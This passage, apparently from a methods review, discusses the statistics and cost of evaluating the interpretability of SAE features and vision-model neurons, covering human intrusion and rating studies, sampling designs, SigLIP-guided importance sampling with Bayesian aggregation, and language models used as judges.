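Paulo and Belrose gave people 10 to 20 trials per feature, and people scored below 30% on one feature in seven. Some of those low scores were probably due to chance. If people's long-run accuracy on a feature is 45%, they still have a 12% chance of scoring below 30% in 15 trials. Perfect scores are uncertain too, although the formula gives them a margin of error of zero. A score of 15 out of 15 is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 78%.

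The number of trials needed also depends on the number of options. To rule out guessing at the usual 5% level, a person needs 7 right answers out of 15 with five options, but 12 out of 15 with two. A two-option task therefore needs more trials to show that people understand a mediocre feature at all.

The largest human study of this kind is less precise for single units than its size suggests. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* collected 133,310 answers on 767 units, but only 76,000 passed the quality checks. That leaves about 99 per unit, spread over several conditions, such as natural and synthetic reference images. The target was 30 answers per unit in each condition, which gives a margin of error of ±14 percentage points at 80% accuracy.

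*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) puts the cost of that study at $12,000, which works out to 9 cents per answer collected and 16 cents per usable answer. Measuring each of the roughly 32,000 features in one of Paulo and Belrose's SAEs to within 5 points would take about 11 million answers and cost about a million dollars, even at 9 cents each.

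### How much one rating is worth

An odd-one-out answer is scored as either right or wrong. Someone who narrowed the choice to two passages and picked the wrong one gets the same score as someone who had no idea and guessed wrong. A rating can reflect partial understanding, so it can carry more information than an odd-one-out answer.

The topic data from Lau and colleagues give a rough estimate of how many more judgements intrusion needs than rating. A single rating had a reliability of about 0.45, and the same kind of calculation gives about 0.22 for a single intrusion answer. To reach a reliability of 0.8, a team would need about five ratings per topic or about 14 intrusion answers. Hoyle and colleagues used at least 15 workers per topic, which was therefore about right for intrusion and more than ratings needed.

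Reliability only accounts for errors that differ between raters, though, not for gaps in knowledge that all the raters share. The calculation also assumes that each rating comes from a different person, because extra ratings from one person don't cancel out that person's tendency to rate harshly or leniently.

Suppose raters differ in severity by a standard deviation of 0.5 points on a five-point scale, and each rating also has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. If one person rates 100 features from a dictionary, the random error in the average shrinks to 0.08 points, but the person's severity shifts every rating equally. The average will typically be off by about 0.5 points, however many more features the person rates. If ten people rate ten features each, the typical error is 0.18 points.

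Researchers can also get a graded answer from a forced-choice task by asking people how confident they are. In *Scale Alone*, people who saw natural reference images were right more often when they were more confident, for almost all models. With synthetic images, this was true for two models at most. Confidence ratings may therefore add little when people don't understand the examples.

### One feature or a whole dictionary

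A team that wants to use a particular feature, for instance as a detector, needs many trials on that feature. A team that wants to compare two dictionaries should spread its trials over many features. The standard error of a dictionary's average accuracy is

SE = √((v + w/n) / N)

where N is the number of features, n is the number of trials per feature, v is how much the features' true accuracies vary, and w is the average of p(1 − p). More trials per feature shrink only the w/n part, whereas more features shrink everything.

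Suppose true accuracies vary around 80% with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the team can afford 3,000 trials per dictionary:

| Design | Margin for the dictionary's average | Margin for one feature |
|---|---|---|
| 30 features, 100 trials each | ±5.5 points | ±8 points |
| 100 features, 30 trials each | ±3.2 points | ±14 points |
| 1,000 features, 3 trials each | ±1.6 points | ±45 points |

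With three trials per feature, the team learns almost nothing about any one feature but gets the best of the three comparisons. The formula doesn't account for differences between people, so each person should still judge features from both dictionaries.

*Scale Alone* set its sample size in advance. A pilot study on two models found a difference of 10 percentage points, which the team judged large enough to matter in practice. A power calculation, which estimates how much data a study needs to detect an effect of a given size, called for at least 86 units per model. The team used 84 because that many units, with 30 answers each, divide evenly among 63 people doing 40 trials each. By the formula above, the margin on the difference between two models is about ±5 points. The finding that scale made no difference therefore rules out large effects but not a gain of two or three points.

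### Choosing which images people judge

Researchers can also save money by asking people only the most informative questions. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Top Activations* to test written explanations of neurons in two image models. Most such studies show people the images that activate a neuron most strongly and ask whether the explanation fits. According to *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), this measures only recall, which here means the share of strongly activating images that contain the concept. The explanation "animal" would get a perfect score for a neuron that fires only on mountain goats.

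Oikarinen and colleagues instead measured the correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of the concept across 50,000 images. Mechanical Turk workers saw an explanation with 15 images and selected the images that showed the concept, without having to judge whether the neuron was interpretable. Each judgement cost 0.4 cents, so three judgements on all 50,000 images would have cost $600 per explanation.

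A small random sample would be cheaper, but it might not contain a single example of a rare concept. The team therefore used SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, to help choose the images. The probability of choosing image x was

q(x) = 0.8 · s(x) + 0.2 · u(x)

where u(x) is the same for every image. The other part, s(x), is largest for images that SigLIP thinks contain the concept and that also strongly activate the neuron. To undo the resulting bias, the team weighted each judgement by u(x)/q(x). An image ten times as likely to be chosen as under random sampling counts a tenth as much. The 0.2 ensures that no image gets more than five times the normal weight.

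This method needed about 13 times fewer images than random sampling for the same accuracy. It helps more when SigLIP recognises the concept. With 180 images, the average error in the estimated correlation fell from 68% to 9% for concepts that SigLIP detected almost perfectly. For concepts it could hardly detect, the error stayed at about 27%. Many SAE features for text would need a different guide, and obscure features might benefit least.

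The workers also made mistakes about 23% of the time. If a concept appears in 50 of 50,000 images, a worker with that error rate would correctly select about 38 of them and wrongly select about 11,500 others. Even a majority vote among three workers would produce far more false positives than true positives.

Oikarinen and colleagues handled this with Bayes' rule, which combines the workers' answers with a prior estimate of how likely the concept is to be present. With a prior of 5%, three "yes" answers out of three raise the probability to 66%, but two out of three raise it only to 15%. Under a majority vote, both results would count equally as a yes. The Bayesian method cut the number of judgements needed per image about threefold, and the two methods together cut the total cost about 40-fold, to $2.16 per explanation.

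These savings depend on the material. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), an earlier version of the study, estimated a 13% error rate from five neurons with clear concepts such as "lizard". The 23% comes from a later test with ten neurons. The Bayesian method also assumes that workers make mistakes independently, so it would treat three workers who all mistake an ibex for a deer as strong evidence.

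Better raters are another option. In the ten-neuron test, the workers' agreement was 0.395 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Three of the authors reached 0.774 on a sample of the same material. In the main study, the workers' agreement was lower, at 0.191 for one model and 0.274 for the other, partly because some explanations were vague.

### When the helper model favours a contestant

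The main study compared five methods of explaining neurons, using 1,000 explanations, and cost $2,160. Linear Explanations had the highest average correlation, 0.21. That is low in absolute terms, since a concept with that correlation accounts for less than 5% of the variation in a neuron's activation. Oikarinen and colleagues think Linear Explanations probably did best because it was the only method designed to fit the whole range of activations rather than mainly the strongest.

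There is a complication, however. Linear Explanations used SigLIP to find its explanations, and the team used SigLIP's opinion of each image as the prior in its main results. The team also published results with the same prior for every image. For one of the two models, a vision transformer, the winner's lead over the runner-up, CLIP-Dissect, depends heavily on this choice:

| Prior | Linear Explanations | CLIP-Dissect | p-value |
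|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP's opinion | 0.245 | 0.157 | 0.004 |
| Same for every image | 0.102 | 0.093 | 0.43 |

A good prior removes noise, so the larger lead may be real and hidden in the noisier results. The lead may also be larger because the SigLIP prior favors SigLIP's own earlier choices. Replacing SigLIP with SigLIP 2 gave similar results, but SigLIP 2 is a newer version of the same model and may have the same biases. A prior from an unrelated model would be a better check.

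In the same study, SigLIP alone was about as accurate as 800 human judgements per explanation, or as 100 combined with SigLIP's score. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend using only SigLIP if a team can't afford 100 judgements per explanation, combining it with human judgements between 100 and 1,000, and using human judgements alone above 1,000. These thresholds come from ten neurons whose concepts match standard image categories. Human judgements would probably be worth paying for on smaller budgets if SigLIP couldn't recognise the concepts.

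### Language models that look for intruders

For text features, a language model can do the same forced-choice task as a person. In their 2025 preprint, Paulo and Belrose gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 50 odd-one-out trials on each of the 56 features that people had judged. The rank correlation between the model's accuracy and people's was 0.85. The 2026 conference version covers 105 features, with a correlation of 0.83 and an average human accuracy of 64%.

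A correlation of 0.83 is close to the highest these data allow. The published shares of high- and low-scoring features imply a standard deviation of about 25 points in the human scores, and some of that spread is noise from having only 10 to 20 trials. Even if the model and the people had the same true accuracy on every feature, noise in both sets of scores would limit the correlation to about 0.87. This is a rough estimate, but it suggests the model ranked these features much as people did.

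Paulo and Belrose also compared two people's scores on 40 features and found a correlation of 0.87. Claude's correlations with the same two people were 0.86 and 0.69. Each person did only three to five trials per feature, so noise alone should have limited their correlation to about 0.5 if they had seen different trials. They probably saw the same trials and found the same ones hard. If so, the 0.87 shows that two people answer the same questions similarly, but not that so few trials are enough to score a feature.

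Rank correlations also ignore how high the scores are. People mostly scored higher than Claude. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, averaged 27%, not far above the 20% expected from guessing. A claim such as "a third of features score above 80%" therefore depends on which person or model did the task.

Paulo and Belrose consider it good news that people scored higher than the model, because this suggests it wasn't relying on patterns people can't see. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and much stronger models have since appeared. A model that can read base64 and Bengali could find intruders that most people would miss, and its accuracy would overstate how well people understand the feature. Researchers should therefore repeat the comparison with people whenever they adopt a new judge.

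A judge doesn't have to do the same task as people to rank features similarly. On the 105 features, Paulo and Belrose report these correlations with people's odd-one-out accuracy:

| Automated test | Correlation with people |
|---|---|
| Small embedding model, fine-tuned | 0.78 |
| Fuzzing by a language model | 0.77 |
| Odd-one-out by a language model | 0.75 |
| Detection by a language model | 0.48 |

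The embedding model in the preprint did poorly. For the conference version, the team fine-tuned a different one on marked passages, which raised the correlation from about 0.42 to 0.78. The fine-tuned model needs far less compute than a large language model, but it may be less dependable for unclear features because the team trained it on features that had scored well on fuzzing and detection.

The evidence for image features is weaker. Klindt and colleagues tried to predict people's choices in the two-alternative task with software that picks the test image most similar to the reference images. The software matched people's choices moderately well for early layers of one model, with an AUROC of up to 0.71, but less well for later layers, where units tend to respond to more abstract properties.

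### Language models that give ratings

Language models can also do both of the original topic-model tasks. Stammbach and colleagues (2023) had a model rate topics and look for intruder words. Tan and D'Souza (*Bridging the Evaluation Gap*, 2025) ask a model to rate a topic's coherence from 1 to 3, and separately to list any words that don't fit. They repeat the second request five times and count a word as an outlier if the model lists it at least three times.

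To check that the model can find outliers, the researchers insert an unrelated word, such as "Shakespeare", and see whether the model lists it. The model passes even if it also lists other words, so unlike an odd-one-out task, this isn't a forced choice, and the model's leniency or severity can affect the result. A model severe enough to list every word would always pass. Requiring the model to name exactly one word would fix this, as would counting how often it wrongly lists words from a topic that people consider coherent.

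A model's severity matters as much as a person's when it gives ratings. In the essay-marking study described earlier, language models differed in severity far more than trained people did. Averaging 50 ratings of a feature from one model doesn't remove that model's severity, just as averaging 50 ratings from one person wouldn't remove theirs. As with people, much of the severity cancels if the same model rates both dictionaries, but ratings from papers that used different models aren't comparable unless those models also rated a shared set of features.

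A model can correlate highly with people and still be too lenient. Suppose it gives the same ratings as people, except that it adds a point to every rating from 1 to 4. Its ratings would still correlate highly with theirs, but under a rule that requires at least a 4, every feature that people rated 3 would now pass. Liu and colleagues used such a cut-off. Their model's ratings correlated well with those of two researchers, but the correlation doesn't show how often the model and the researchers agreed on whether a feature reached 4, which is what matters for the pass rate.

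Anchoring is easier to control in a model than in a person. Paulo and Belrose start every trial in a fresh context, so the model can't remember earlier features, whereas their human participants could. A model that rates each feature in a fresh context likewise can't become harsher after seeing a very clear feature. If a team puts 50 features into one prompt to save money, the earlier features can influence the later ratings.

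The examples in the prompt can also act as anchors. Paulo and Belrose begin each trial with a few invented examples of the task. In a forced-choice task, these may help or confuse the model, but they can't make it score every feature generously. In a rating task, an ordinary feature given as an example of a 5 could raise every score, and a fresh context wouldn't help because the same example appears each time. Researchers could easily measure this effect by having the model rate the same features with several sets of examples and in several orders. This would be hard to do with people because they would remember the features.
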